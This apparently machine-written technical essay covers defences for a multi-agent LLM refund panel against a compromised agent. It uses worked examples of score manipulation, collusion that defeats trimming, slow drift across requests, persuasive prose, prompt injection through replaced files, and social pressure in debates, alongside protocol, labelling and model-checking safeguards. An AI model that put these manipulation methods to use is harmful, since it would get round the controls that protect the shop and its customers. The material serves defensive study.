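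If the honest agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the compromised agent sends 1, the honest scores move to 0.25, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in one round. If it sends 0, they move to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25. The compromised agent can still influence the scores within the honest range, so the rule doesn't provide noninterference. It can raise the scores further by sending a plausible 0.4 instead of 1, which leaves one honest agent at 0.325 and the others where they would be if it had sent 1. When the honest agents disagree about a request, say at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the compromised agent can decide the outcome by sending 1 or 0. The guarantee only covers requests that all four honest agents would refuse.

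Trimming also removes the influence of an honest agent that is the only one to spot the receipt, because the others discard its score of 1 just as they would discard an attacker's. Anchored averaging would at least let it move the others' scores a little. Both rules use only the scores, which don't show whether an agent has a good reason or is attacking, so any limit on an attacker's influence also applies to the honest agent.

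Scores stay in the honest range on any network, but the honest agents are sure to reach agreement only if the network is connected well enough. If one group starts at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and each member hears only one agent from the other group, then with *F* = 1 every member discards that outside score as extreme and neither group moves. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that hears *r* or more agents outside the group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives (2*F* + 1)-robustness as a sufficient condition for agreement when each honest agent hears at most *F* compromised ones. For one compromised agent, a 3-robust network is therefore enough. Five agents that all hear each other form such a network, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each of them hears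 at least three agents outside the group.

Larger panels don't need every agent to hear from every other. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides that builds on LeBlanc and colleagues' results, starts with five fully connected agents and adds newcomers one at a time, each linked to four existing agents. The network stays robust enough to tolerate one compromised agent at any size, but a panel of 101 agents built this way doesn't necessarily tolerate more than one.

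The conditions depend on what the attacker can do. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives separate conditions for limits on the number of compromised agents in the whole network, their number among each agent's neighbours, and their share of those neighbours. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) also distinguishes malicious agents, which send every neighbour the same message and so suit broadcast networks, from the Byzantine agents of the older literature, which can send different neighbours different messages. If the refund panel posts its scores on a shared board, a compromised agent has to show everyone the same number. With private messages, it could send 1 to one colleague and 0 to another. The argument about the honest range still holds with private messages, because it applies to each receiving agent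 separately, but the condition for agreement needs to be checked again.

### More compromised agents than the rule allows for

Two colluding agents can defeat a rule that trims one. Suppose three honest agents have the score *h* and two compromised agents stay at 1. Each honest agent discards one of the 1s and keeps the other, so its new score is (3*h* + 1)/4. If the honest agents start at 0, their scores rise to 0.25, 0.44 and then 0.58, and the shop pays after three rounds.

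| Rule on the refund panel | Honest scores settle at, with one agent staying at 1 | Honest scores settle at, with two agents staying at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Half anchor, half average | 1/6 + 5*h*/6 | 2/7 + 5*h*/7 |
| Trim one, then average | *h* | 1 |
| Trim two, then average | *h* | *h* |

The anchored panel degrades gradually. With one compromised agent, it pays only if the honest agents start above 0.4, and with two, that threshold falls to 0.3. The panel that trims one goes from complete protection to none when a second agent is compromised.

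*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) argues for anchoring because it always gives some bound on the error, whereas trimming needs an estimate of how many agents are malicious and a network robust enough for that number. Checking the robustness of a large network takes too much computing. In the paper's simulation, two malicious agents attacked a sparse network with three links per agent, and the anchored rule did better than trimming. However, the comparison used the best value of λ, which a designer who doesn't know the attack would have to guess.

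For five agents that all hear each other, trimming looks like the better choice, because the network condition holds and the owner can also trim two scores on each side of an agent's own. The honest scores then stay in the honest range even if two agents collude, and the median of all five is at most the highest honest score. The drawback is that if all five scores differ, the middle agent discards the two above its own and the two below, and so learns nothing from the other agents. With three compromised agents, no rule can guarantee that limit on the median, because the three can set the median without changing the other two agents' scores.

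Both kinds of limit assume that each request starts from fresh scores. Suppose instead that the agents carry their scores over, perhaps because each one keeps a running note on how trustworthy the customer is and uses it as the starting score for the next request. On the anchored panel, the anchor now moves with every request. The honest agents' distance from 1 shrinks to 5/6 of what it was each time, so from *h* = 0 their final score on the *k*th request is

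1 − (5/6)*ᵏ*.

The combined score is 0.17 on the first request, 0.31 on the second, 0.42 on the third and 0.52 on the fourth, which the shop pays. No single request moves the score by more than the limit of 1/6. The panel that trims one is safe from this drift as long as only one agent is compromised, because its score stays in the honest range on every request, however many there are. This is another reason to trim if the owner can't be sure what the agents remember.

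### Ordinary code has to do the arithmetic

All of these results apply to arithmetic rules for combining scores. A language model prompted to "move halfway towards the average" may do so, or it may move further because another agent sounded confident. For the theorem to apply, each agent should give one score before it sees anything from the others, and an ordinary program should then do the trimming and averaging and take the median. The language models take no part in the exchange after their first answer, so it can pool the judgements they have already made but can't lead any of them to read the receipt again.

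Most designers want more than numbers from a panel. In the systems that *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, each worker agent submits a numerical score along with other material, such as a rationale in ordinary language. If the refund agents read each other's rationales and then score the request again, the text can move a score by any amount. The weight matrix has no entry for this influence, and trimming the compromised agent's score does not remove its rationale.

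The agents' wording can matter even when their number and position stay the same. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 80 agents argued one side of a topic to 200 language models that played ordinary forum users. A compassionate style produced a larger overall shift than moral condemnation.

Applying a robust formula afterwards doesn't fix this. Wang and colleagues tested their attacks against several rules, including DecentLLMs, in which several language models grade every answer. It combines the grades with a geometric median, which resists outliers, and picks the answer with the highest result. When the attacker knew the rule, the manager's model and the honest answers, the attack still made the final answer wrong in 90 to 94 per cent of tasks. This is probably because all the graders read the same malicious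 text, which left too few sound grades for the median to work.

### A rule for written answers

SecMAS, a rule from Wang and colleagues, applies the idea of trimming to text by picking the answer most similar to its nearest neighbours. It adapts a rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017 for combining lists of numbers in machine learning. Taking the median of each number in an embedding separately would not work, because a single number in an embedding generally has no meaning by itself. SecMAS returns one of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't need a language model to merge them.

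Alongside the lower limit of 1 − *C*²ε on similarity to the correct answer, Wang and colleagues prove a second result on the same assumption about honest answers. It concerns an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. If that answer has similarity *c* to the correct one, the selected answer's similarity to the attacker's is less than

*c* + 2*C*√(ε(1 − *c*)) − *C*²ε

with the same probability as before. In the earlier case of five agents with one compromised and ε at 0.01, a *c* of 0.3 means that the selected answer is less than 0.72 similar to what the attacker wanted. Neither result helps if the attacker's answer is itself above the lower limit of 0.91, as a note with "refuse" changed to "approve" might be.

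The measurements of SecMAS are more impressive than its theorems. Wang and colleagues built systems for 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, and two agents in one group were malicious. The attack, ReMA, drafted malicious answers, tried them on a copy of the system and revised them over as many as 15 rounds. It succeeded in up to 100 per cent of tasks when the systems used other rules for combining answers, but in no more than 2 per cent in any field when they used SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the honest answers. Without an attack, SecMAS gave answers about as good as the other rules did.

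The theorem probably doesn't explain this success. With ten agents and two compromised, *C*² is about 10.2, so the lower limit is above zero only if every honest answer in the group has a similarity of more than about 0.90 to the correct one. In the tests without attacks, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78. If the answers to subtasks were no closer than that, the lower limit would be about −1.2, which would guarantee nothing because cosine similarity is never below −1. Wang and colleagues would then have shown protection only against the attacks they tried, with no proof that it extends to others. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when honest answers vary in quality, and that stronger attacks designed for SecMAS may succeed.

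The choice of *f*, the assumed maximum number of malicious agents, shows the same gap. With *f* at 1, SecMAS became vulnerable to two malicious agents. With *f* at 2, 3 or 4 it remained robust and the quality of answers hardly changed, so Wang and colleagues suggest setting *f* to half the group minus one. For ten agents that is 4, which raises *C* to 5 and, with ε at 0.01, lowers the theorem's lower limit from about 0.90 to 0.75. The setting that looks safest in the tests therefore has the weaker proven guarantee. The tests are also weakened by their reliance on GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the tasks and the correct answers, helped to craft the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, although Claude Opus 5 checked the correct answers.

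### Do these formulas describe language models?

If ordinary code combines the opinions, it follows the DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen formula as an instruction, whether or not the formula describes anyone's psychology. But if language models talk freely and revise their own scores, the formula is a hypothesis about how they behave, and a calculated result such as the limit of 1/6 is reliable only to the extent that the hypothesis is accurate.

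Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI*, argue that people who build and evaluate multi-agent systems should start from social theory. They think a group's behaviour comes from its agents' interactions over time, so treating the agents as separate and unchanging leaves out what produces that behaviour. They describe a social system by how agents produce information, how they influence one another and who is connected to whom. They say any model of a social system should allow for four features: agents follow different strategies, the network makes their behaviour interdependent, the agents and the network change each other, and the distribution of behaviour drifts even without an outside shock.

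Much of this is hard to dispute. An engineer who tests five refund agents separately and multiplies their error rates assumes their errors are independent, which is false once the agents talk to each other. The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. A reading note on it, *Social theory should be a structural prior for agentic AI*, traces the framework to the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models and describes a case study of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with about 39,700 agents and 2.1 million posts. Well-connected agents gained and lost karma, the site's measure of approval, differently from agents at the edge of the network. Changes in an agent's karma also correlated with its neighbours' karma. But karma measures how other users received an agent's posts, and an agent can gain it without changing anyone's mind, so the study doesn't supply the influence weights needed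 to guarantee a panel's behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) study the same platform with more direct measures of influence, including how far individual agents resist change and how long influence lasts.

Researchers disagree about whether the classical formulas fit language models. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes how language models deliberate, so that the group's result is a weighted mix of the agents' first beliefs. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also applies both models, but notes that plain averaging misses agents' tendency to give more weight to like-minded agents. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) questions the classical models' basic assumption of an internal state that builds up from round to round, because its data suggest that language models respond only to the current prompt. An agent's anchor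 would then exist only while its first score remained in the prompt, and a developer who shortened the prompt to save money could remove the anchor without noticing.

He and colleagues object that classical models assume people of limited rationality who don't coordinate, and so can't describe a coordinated group of AI agents. One of their results also fits neither formula. When they withdrew the 80 persuading agents after ten rounds, the simulated users soon returned most of the way to their earlier views, but when they waited thirty rounds, the shift lasted. With fixed anchors, the users should have gone back in both cases, and with plain averaging, they should have kept the shift in both. Ng and colleagues could reply that they expect the weights in their framework to change over time. That is a fair answer, but if the weights may change in any way at all, the shop's owner can't use the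 model to work out a number to promise.

The most important assumption for the refund panel, that no score leaves the range of the first scores, is easier to check. It holds under both formulas with any fixed weights, so five agents that all start below 0.5 should never produce an approval by talking. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models drifted towards accurate information and consensus whatever character they were playing. That kind of drift comes from the model's training, which neither formula includes. If five honest agents regularly talked each other from 0.4 up to 0.7, the limit of 1/6 would not apply to their conversation, even if their new conclusion was correct. The owner could notice this from a log of yes and no votes, without the agents' exact scores.

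## Limiting influence through protocols and closed channels

No formula for combining scores can limit what an agent achieves by arguing in prose. To limit that, the shop's owner has to restrict the steps agents may take, the messages they may send, and the data that may affect a payment. These restrictions can support theorems that hold whatever the language models write, but only if something other than the models enforces them.

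### Banning actions in advance

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered buildings full of mobile robots programmed by different people. Nobody could program a hundred robots as one system and reprogram them whenever one joined or left, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. A social law avoids both problems by forbidding some actions in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots collide head-on, and they need no central controller or negotiation.

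Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law is for robots that cannot sense each other on a grid of *n* by *n* squares, where *n* is even. At every step, each robot must move along a fixed loop that passes through each square once. No two squares on the loop lead to the same next square, so robots that start on different squares stay on different squares. Each robot can reach any goal within *n*² steps. The law is wasteful because a robot on a ten-by-ten grid has to make 99 moves to reach a goal just behind it. For robots that can see neighbouring squares, they give a looser law with one-way lanes and a first-come, first-served rule at junctions. This law also prevents collisions but lets robots plan much shorter routes.

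Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law automatically is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Their guarantee against collisions also holds only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998), in *stable social laws*, adds that if each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some of them to obey.

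### A traffic protocol and its two proofs

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) develops this idea into a protocol for self-driving cars on a grid of roads. In each time step, the cars take turns choosing an action and signalling it to the cars around them, and those further ahead go first. If a lane change would conflict with another car's plans, the cars compare how many steps each has gone without progress, and the one with the higher count has priority.

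Every car also has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. The protocol allows an action only if it causes no collision and leaves every car with a safe backup plan. The safety proof works by induction. If every car has a safe backup plan at the start of a step, each has at least one allowed action, since it can always brake. Whatever allowed actions the cars take, none of them collide, and every car starts the next step with a safe backup plan. So if all the cars have safe backup plans when they enter the road, they will have them at every later step.

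Cai and colleagues separately prove liveness, meaning that every car reaches its destination, because cars that never moved would also be safe. The proof requires sparse traffic, since cars on a closed loop of road can all end up waiting for the car in front. If the smallest loop has *M* squares, not counting intersections, the number of cars *N* on the whole network must satisfy *N* < *M* − 1. With a smallest loop of 20 squares, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars across the network.

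The limit is conservative. Cai and colleagues simulated heavier traffic than it allows, with 100 runs on each of three maps, and saw no deadlocks or collisions. But on average, only 77, 36 and 43 per cent of the cars on the three maps had arrived when the runs ended after 250 steps. Cars kept entering throughout, so some had little time to reach their destinations.

Both proofs assume error-free messages, traffic lights at every intersection, and no pedestrians or cyclists. They also assume that every car follows the protocol. If one car cuts in within another's braking distance, the second car loses its safe backup plan even though it has broken no rule. The protocol tolerates no compromised agents, unlike the trimming rule for scores, which tolerates a stated number.

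### Why a rule in a prompt is weaker

The shop's owner could write a social law into each agent's prompt, such as "send the others your score and nothing else". *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares such norms with those of older multi-agent systems. The older norms were formal rules that a program could process directly, so a designer could prove that certain bad states would never occur if the agents complied. A norm for a language model is a sentence in a prompt or a tendency from training, and nobody can establish exactly how the model interprets a word like "privacy".

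*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a common distinction between regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, and enforcement, which uses monitoring and sanctions. A sentence in a prompt makes the act less likely, by an amount that someone has to measure, but by itself it is neither regimentation nor enforcement. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) traces the difficulty to the older field's definition of a norm, which assumes that the experimenter designed how agents process norms. With language models, researchers may not know how this processing works. A proof that assumes every agent complies therefore relies on something the design does not guarantee.

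Norms written into prompts can still work well in tests. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that did one another favours outside the intended workflow. Instructing them to edit only the resources their own task required eliminated the favours, and the agents that owned the resources still completed all their tasks. An instruction to send requests only through an administrator stopped direct requests, but it also suppressed cooperation. These results are encouraging for agents with no strong reason to disobey. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competitive settings, where one agent's gain is another's loss. It also puts norms in the prompts, but adds a procedure for agents to report one another and have offenders removed, which would be unnecessary if the prompts were enough.

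The stronger option is to put the rule in the software around the models. Researchers on "electronic institutions" did this two decades ago by separating the permitted roles and messages from the agents' internal workings. Advocates of this approach claimed that its guarantees did not depend on what was inside the agents. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that they asserted these guarantees by construction and verified them formally "where at all". On the refund panel, the owner can build the agents' programs without an operation for sending prose to one another. A model may then write any prose, but none of it reaches the other agents.

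### One global description, several local programs

Fixed rules about messages can leave even honest agents waiting for each other or mistaking a message for something else. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid this by having the designer write a single description of the whole exchange, from which software derives a program for each agent. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications, with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

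Their language has few constructs. An agent can send a message or carry out a local action, such as a model call, a tool call or a question to a person. Each "if" and loop has one owner, which alone decides how the exchange continues. The derivation, called projection, keeps the parts of the description that involve a given agent. It also adds messages from each owner to announce its decision to the agents that need it.

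In one of the paper's examples, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should see it. An executor carries out the plan in either case, and an orchestrator writes the final summary. Projection gives four local programs:

| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide whether it needs review. Announce the decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If it needs review, send the plan to the reviewer; otherwise, record that there was no review. Send the plan to the executor. |
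| Reviewer | Wait for the planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the plan, criticise it and send the critique to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The announcement to the orchestrator keeps it from taking messages in the wrong order. If the reviewer is slow, the executor's result can arrive before the critique. An orchestrator that took whichever message arrived first would then take the result, and the run would no longer match the global description. Because the orchestrator has received the planner's decision, it takes the critique first and leaves the result in the queue.

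Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs and the global description allow the same complete runs, apart from the added announcements. They also prove that any partial run can continue to a complete one, so the agents cannot deadlock. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. An engineer who wrote the four programs by hand would have to look for deadlocks afterwards, for instance by model checking.

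The theorems exclude deadlocks, messages of the wrong type and disagreements about which branch to follow. They don't show that the models' answers are right, that the task will succeed or that every scheduler will give every agent its turn, and they assume that loops end. The workflow itself can also be wrong for the job. In the example, the executor doesn't wait for the reviewer, so the critique can change the summary but can't stop a bad plan. Giving the reviewer a veto would require a different workflow.

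The same gap appeared in a small test in which Bollig and colleagues asked language models to write global descriptions for an arithmetic task. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the automatic checks and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer. Under the instructions, the whole result should have been 0 if a division by zero occurred, but those four workflows replaced only the division with 0.

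For the refund panel, the owner could write a description in which all five agents submit a first score before any of them receives a message from another. As long as the agents share no files or memory outside the protocol, each first score is then the one the agent would have given alone, which is most of what the trimming theorem had to assume. The type of each message matters too. If the protocol allows only a number, a compromised model can choose a bad number but can't attach a paragraph to it or send a second message. If the protocol allows text, the theorems don't restrict what the text says, so a compromised model can still send a persuasive lie.

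### Labelling data and tracking the labels

Information-flow control tracks the contents of a message after it arrives. Each piece of data carries labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and everything computed from it inherits them. A protected step, such as a payment, rejects any data with a forbidden label. Unlike a filter that looks for suspicious wording, the method doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

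Garby and colleagues proved their noninterference theorem for LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks labels through conversations with language models. A conversation inherits the labels of every message that enters it, and all the model's answers, including code, inherit the conversation's labels. So once agent B has read an untrusted message from agent A, B's next score is untrusted too.

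Labels are easy to lose. Suppose a program sets its decision to "pay" and changes it to "refuse" unless A's message contains a certain word. If the word is there, the program skips the change, and a tracker that labels only the changes the program makes would treat "pay" as trusted, although A's message determined it. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL. LLMbda stops a program if a branch that depends on labelled data would add a message to a conversation that lacks that label.

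To state the theorem, let *C* be the conversation at the start and *e* the program. For a label *m*, imagine an observer who can see only data labelled *m* or lower. The expression *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ means that two conversations look the same to this observer, and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁ means the same for two programs. The expression ⟦*C*, *e*⟧ₘ stands for the probabilities of the possible results, as far as the observer can tell them apart. Leaving out a further label that records which branch the program is in, the theorem is that for every *m*,

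if *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, then ⟦*C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ.

The sign ⌣ means "compatible". Two sides are compatible if adding up the larger of their two probabilities for each result gives at most 1. In words, if two starting points differ only in untrusted data, the trusted results have the same probabilities, except for differences that unfinished runs could account for.

"Probabilistic" means that the theorem compares the probabilities of each result, and "termination-insensitive" means that untrusted data may still affect whether the program finishes. Suppose that after one message the panel's program approves with probability 0.58, refuses with probability 0.40 and otherwise fails to finish. After another message, it approves with probability 0.60 and refuses with probability 0.36. The two cases are compatible because the larger approval probability, 0.60, and the larger refusal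 probability, 0.40, add up to 1, the maximum allowed. Approval and refusal probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would not be compatible with 0.70 and 0.30, because the larger ones, 0.70 and 0.40, add up to 1.10. If the program always finishes, the probabilities must be the same after both messages.

The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that replaces every computation whose label the observer can't see with a blank. This version gives the same results from both starting points, because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so each of its probabilities is at least as large as the real program's from either starting point. Its probabilities add up to at most 1, so the real program's two sets of probabilities are compatible.

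The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including agents that write and run their own code. Garby and colleagues checked it in Lean, which also runs the verified interpreter, so the working system is less likely to differ from the one in the proof. Developers must still label each source of data correctly and put a check at every protected step.

On the refund panel, the owner doesn't know which agent is compromised, so the owner has to treat every agent's messages as untrusted input to the others. Under strict labelling, only scores given before the agents exchange messages can then affect a payment.

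### Removing social cues and keeping the evidence

A less drastic approach would keep the evidence in a discussion but remove the influence of who is speaking, how many agree and how sure they sound. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, studied debates in which five agents discuss a question and an arbiter, another language model, decides. They require that, given the question *q* and the evidence *E*, the decision π be independent of the social conditions *S*:

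π ⊥ *S* | (*q*, *E*), which they take to imply P(π | *q*, *E*, *T*, *S*) ≈ P(π | *q*, *E*).

Here *T* is the transcript of the debate. The formula on the right is stricter than independence from social cues, because *T* appears on only one side. If it held exactly, even a sound argument in the debate could not change the decision, and the debate would serve no purpose. The "≈" also makes the formula a target rather than a guarantee.

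To test whether arbiters meet this target, Mao and colleagues took 100 questions whose evidence contained both safe and hazardous material, and ran each under seven social conditions while keeping the arbiter's evidence the same. The table gives the percentage of decisions that adopted the hazardous advice when all agents used the model deepseek-chat.

| Social condition | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with the remedy |
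|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A minority argues for the hazard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A majority argues for the hazard | 68 | 100 | 2 |
| An agent with a senior title argues for the hazard | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| An agent with a senior title argues against it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents arguing for the hazard sound certain, the others hesitant | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Both sides express measured confidence | 0 | 6 | 0 |

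Three other models gave similar results, with hazardous decisions in 77 to 100 per cent of cases under a hazardous majority. None of the four was among the strongest models by the time the paper appeared. In the authority condition, the prompts told the other agents to defer to the senior one, so the 86 per cent partly measures obedience to an instruction. A larger majority also added more arguments for the hazard to the transcript, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of headcount. Still, the results show that debate can make an arbiter reverse its decision even when its evidence is unchanged.

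In the remedy, a model first reads the evidence and records a provisional decision, called an anchor, before seeing the debate. Software then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the debate transcript. Finally, the arbiter reads the cleaned transcript and may depart from the anchor only if the debate raised verifiable evidence that overrides it.

This greatly reduces the dependence on social conditions but doesn't guarantee independence from them. The cleaned transcript keeps the order and substance of the turns. If three of five agents argue for the hazard in each of three rounds, nine of the fifteen turns still favour it, and the arbiter can respond to that. Two hazardous decisions in 100, against none in the neutral condition, might be chance. But the arbiter also ignored safety precautions in 10 per cent of cases under a hazardous majority and in none under neutral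 conditions, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In the paper's test of individual components, the full remedy also had a failure rate of 5 per cent instead of 2.

Mao and colleagues also tried telling the arbiter to resist social pressure. It then adopted no hazardous advice, but under a hazardous majority 81 per cent of its answers were unusable because they did not follow the required format. A stricter gate on departures from the anchor reduced hazardous decisions to zero. If ordinary code always returned the anchor, the decision would be fully independent of the debate, because the anchor never depends on the transcript, but the debate among the five agents would then serve no purpose. If a model judges when an exception applies, the debate can still influence the decision through that judgement.

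The experiment can't show the downside of this protection, because a single model reading the evidence alone never adopted the hazardous advice. The anchor was therefore safe from the start in every case, so the debate never had an unsafe one to correct.

### What closing a channel costs

Debate sometimes corrects mistakes on the refund panel. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 requests only one agent notices the receipt and has to tell the others, and that in another 5 a compromised agent would persuade the others to pay a fraudulent claim. If each fraud costs the shop £100 and each wrongful refusal costs it £15 in lost business, leaving the channel open costs £500 for the five frauds, and closing it costs £300 for the 20 customers wrongly refused. At £30 per refusal, closing the channel would cost £600, more than the £500 it saves. But there is good reason to lean towards closing the channel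 when in doubt, because these rates won't stay fixed. Fraudsters who learn that the panel can be persuaded will send more requests, while the number of honest requests that need the debate won't rise to match.

Strict policy checks block every task that requires untrusted data to affect a protected action, including useful ones such as paying the amount on a bill. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 unattacked runs without its policy checks and 18 with them.

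One reply to this objection is controlled release. LLMbda has an operation called "endorse", which marks a chosen piece of untrusted data as trusted at a place in the program that a reviewer can inspect. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement cannot create a way for secrets to leak. Even if the owner endorses everything agent A sends, customers' card numbers are as well protected as before, although A can now influence payments.

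With endorsement, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 unattacked runs using GPT-5.2. Without endorsement, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one of the other models and from 31 to 26 with another. Endorsement also let through the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels were not the only reason the other attacks failed, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan contained no step that the attack could have used.

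A designer can make endorsement safer by releasing only one of a few fixed answers. A separate conversation reads the untrusted text and returns, say, one of eight categories, so an attacker can control at most three bits. This limit is useful for the subject line of an email but does not protect a refund, because the decision to pay is itself a single bit. The owner should therefore release something the other agents can check for themselves, never a recommendation.

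In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) suggest choosing, from the laws that let agents achieve their goals, one that restricts them least. The refund panel's owner might ban prose between agents but let each one send the reference number of a document in the order file. Ordinary code would check that the document exists. Every agent would then read all the cited documents in a fresh conversation and give its score before seeing any other agent's. An honest agent that spots the receipt could get the others to look at it, while a compromised one couldn't flatter them or invent a deadline.

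The guarantee must now be that one compromised agent can't win approval for a refund that the other four would each refuse on their own *after reading every document that any agent cited*. The trimming rule supports this guarantee because its starting scores already take those documents into account. A compromised agent can still cite genuine documents selectively. If the order file includes customer uploads, the compromised agent can also point all five agents to a forged receipt, and no restriction on their messages to one another protects against that.

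## Model checking and proof of a finished system

A rule that agents may exchange only document references protects the refund panel only if the panel's software enforces it. The shop's owner can have the finished software verified. One method is model checking, in which a program checks every reachable state of a model of the system for violations of the specification. In another, a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof about the code itself, and a proof assistant checks it.

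### Searching every state of the refund panel

An engineer first builds a model of the panel's possible states and the steps between them. The model needs a finite number of scores, so the engineer might allow only the eleven scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The engineer replaces each language model with a free choice among all the scores that the panel's software would accept, so the search covers anything the language model might do. Suppose the software lets every agent choose any first score and then move at most 0.1 away from it.

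Next, the engineer writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "at every moment" and ◊ means "at some moment". If *F* stands for "at least four first scores are 0.5 or lower", the owner's safety property is

□(*F* → ¬pay).

The model checker then follows every possible step from every starting state and keeps a list of the states it has visited. It stops when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the path that led there, which is the counterexample. A search that tries all one-step paths before any two-step path gives the shortest counterexample. On this panel, it might be:

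1. The first scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.
2. One of the agents at 0.5 moves to 0.6.
3. The other agent at 0.5 moves to 0.6. The median is now 0.6 and the shop pays.

The limit of 0.1 had looked sufficient when the honest agents started at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The counterexample shows the owner a case where it fails and suggests a repair. If the shop pays only when the median exceeds 0.6, four agents that start at or below 0.5 can no longer trigger a payment, and a second search finds no violation.

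Five agents with eleven possible scores each have 11⁵ = 161,051 joint scores. The model must also store the first scores, because the property refers to them. With the limit of 0.1, each agent has 31 possible pairs of first and current score, so the panel has 31⁵ (about 29 million) combinations. An ordinary computer can search these in minutes. Twenty agents have about 6.7 × 10²⁰ joint scores even without the first scores, and a computer that checked a billion joint scores a second would need about 21,000 years.

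One way to shrink the search is to count only how many agents hold each score, which works if the agents all have the same choices and only the median matters. This reduces the number of cases for five agents from 161,051 to 3,003. Twenty agents have about 30 million. The method fails if agents have different roles or permissions, because it then matters which agent holds which score.

A checker can also miss a violation because of how the system was modelled. Take the anchored panel from earlier, where each honest agent averages its own first score with the current average of all five. Suppose the engineer rounds each result to the nearest tenth and rounds ties down. If the four honest agents start at or below 0.5, their next scores are at most 0.55, the average of 0.5 and 0.6. The model rounds 0.55 down to 0.5, so the checker reports that the shop never pays. But the real panel does pay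 when all four start at 0.45. Rounding up would have been safer. The checker might then report violations that can't happen in the real panel, but it wouldn't miss any that can.

Checking the program itself avoids this problem. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes Java Pathfinder, a tool that does this by working through every execution of a Java program. It needs no separate model, but it is typically much slower than checking one. The gap between model and program matters in practice. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that people often write programs for robot swarms by hand from the specification, so nothing guarantees that the two match.

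### What a group of agents can force

Alternating-time temporal logic adds an operator for what a group can bring about. The formula

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ◊pay

is true if agents A and B can together force a payment. The owner wants it to be false for every pair, which makes ten formulas on a panel of five.

If A and B can see the whole state, a simple method can check whether each formula holds. The checker starts with the set of states in which the shop has paid. It then adds every state from which the pair has a joint move that leads into the set, whatever the others do, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The final set contains exactly the states from which the pair can force a payment. Each pass but the last adds at least one state, so the number of passes can't be much larger than the number of states, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. But the model itself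 grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Agents with a partial view are harder to analyse. Suppose the panel's software secretly gives either C or D the casting vote, and the compromised pair can win over either of them but not both. If the pair could see the software's choice, it would always approach the colleague with the casting vote. Because it can't, it has to make the same move in both cases, so it can't force a payment even though each case has a winning move.

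Partial views can only weaken a group, because any plan that works with a partial view also works with a full one. This helps the owner, who wants to show that no pair can force a payment. If the quick check with full information finds no winning plan, none exists with partial information either. The owner has to solve the harder problem only if the quick check finds a winning plan.

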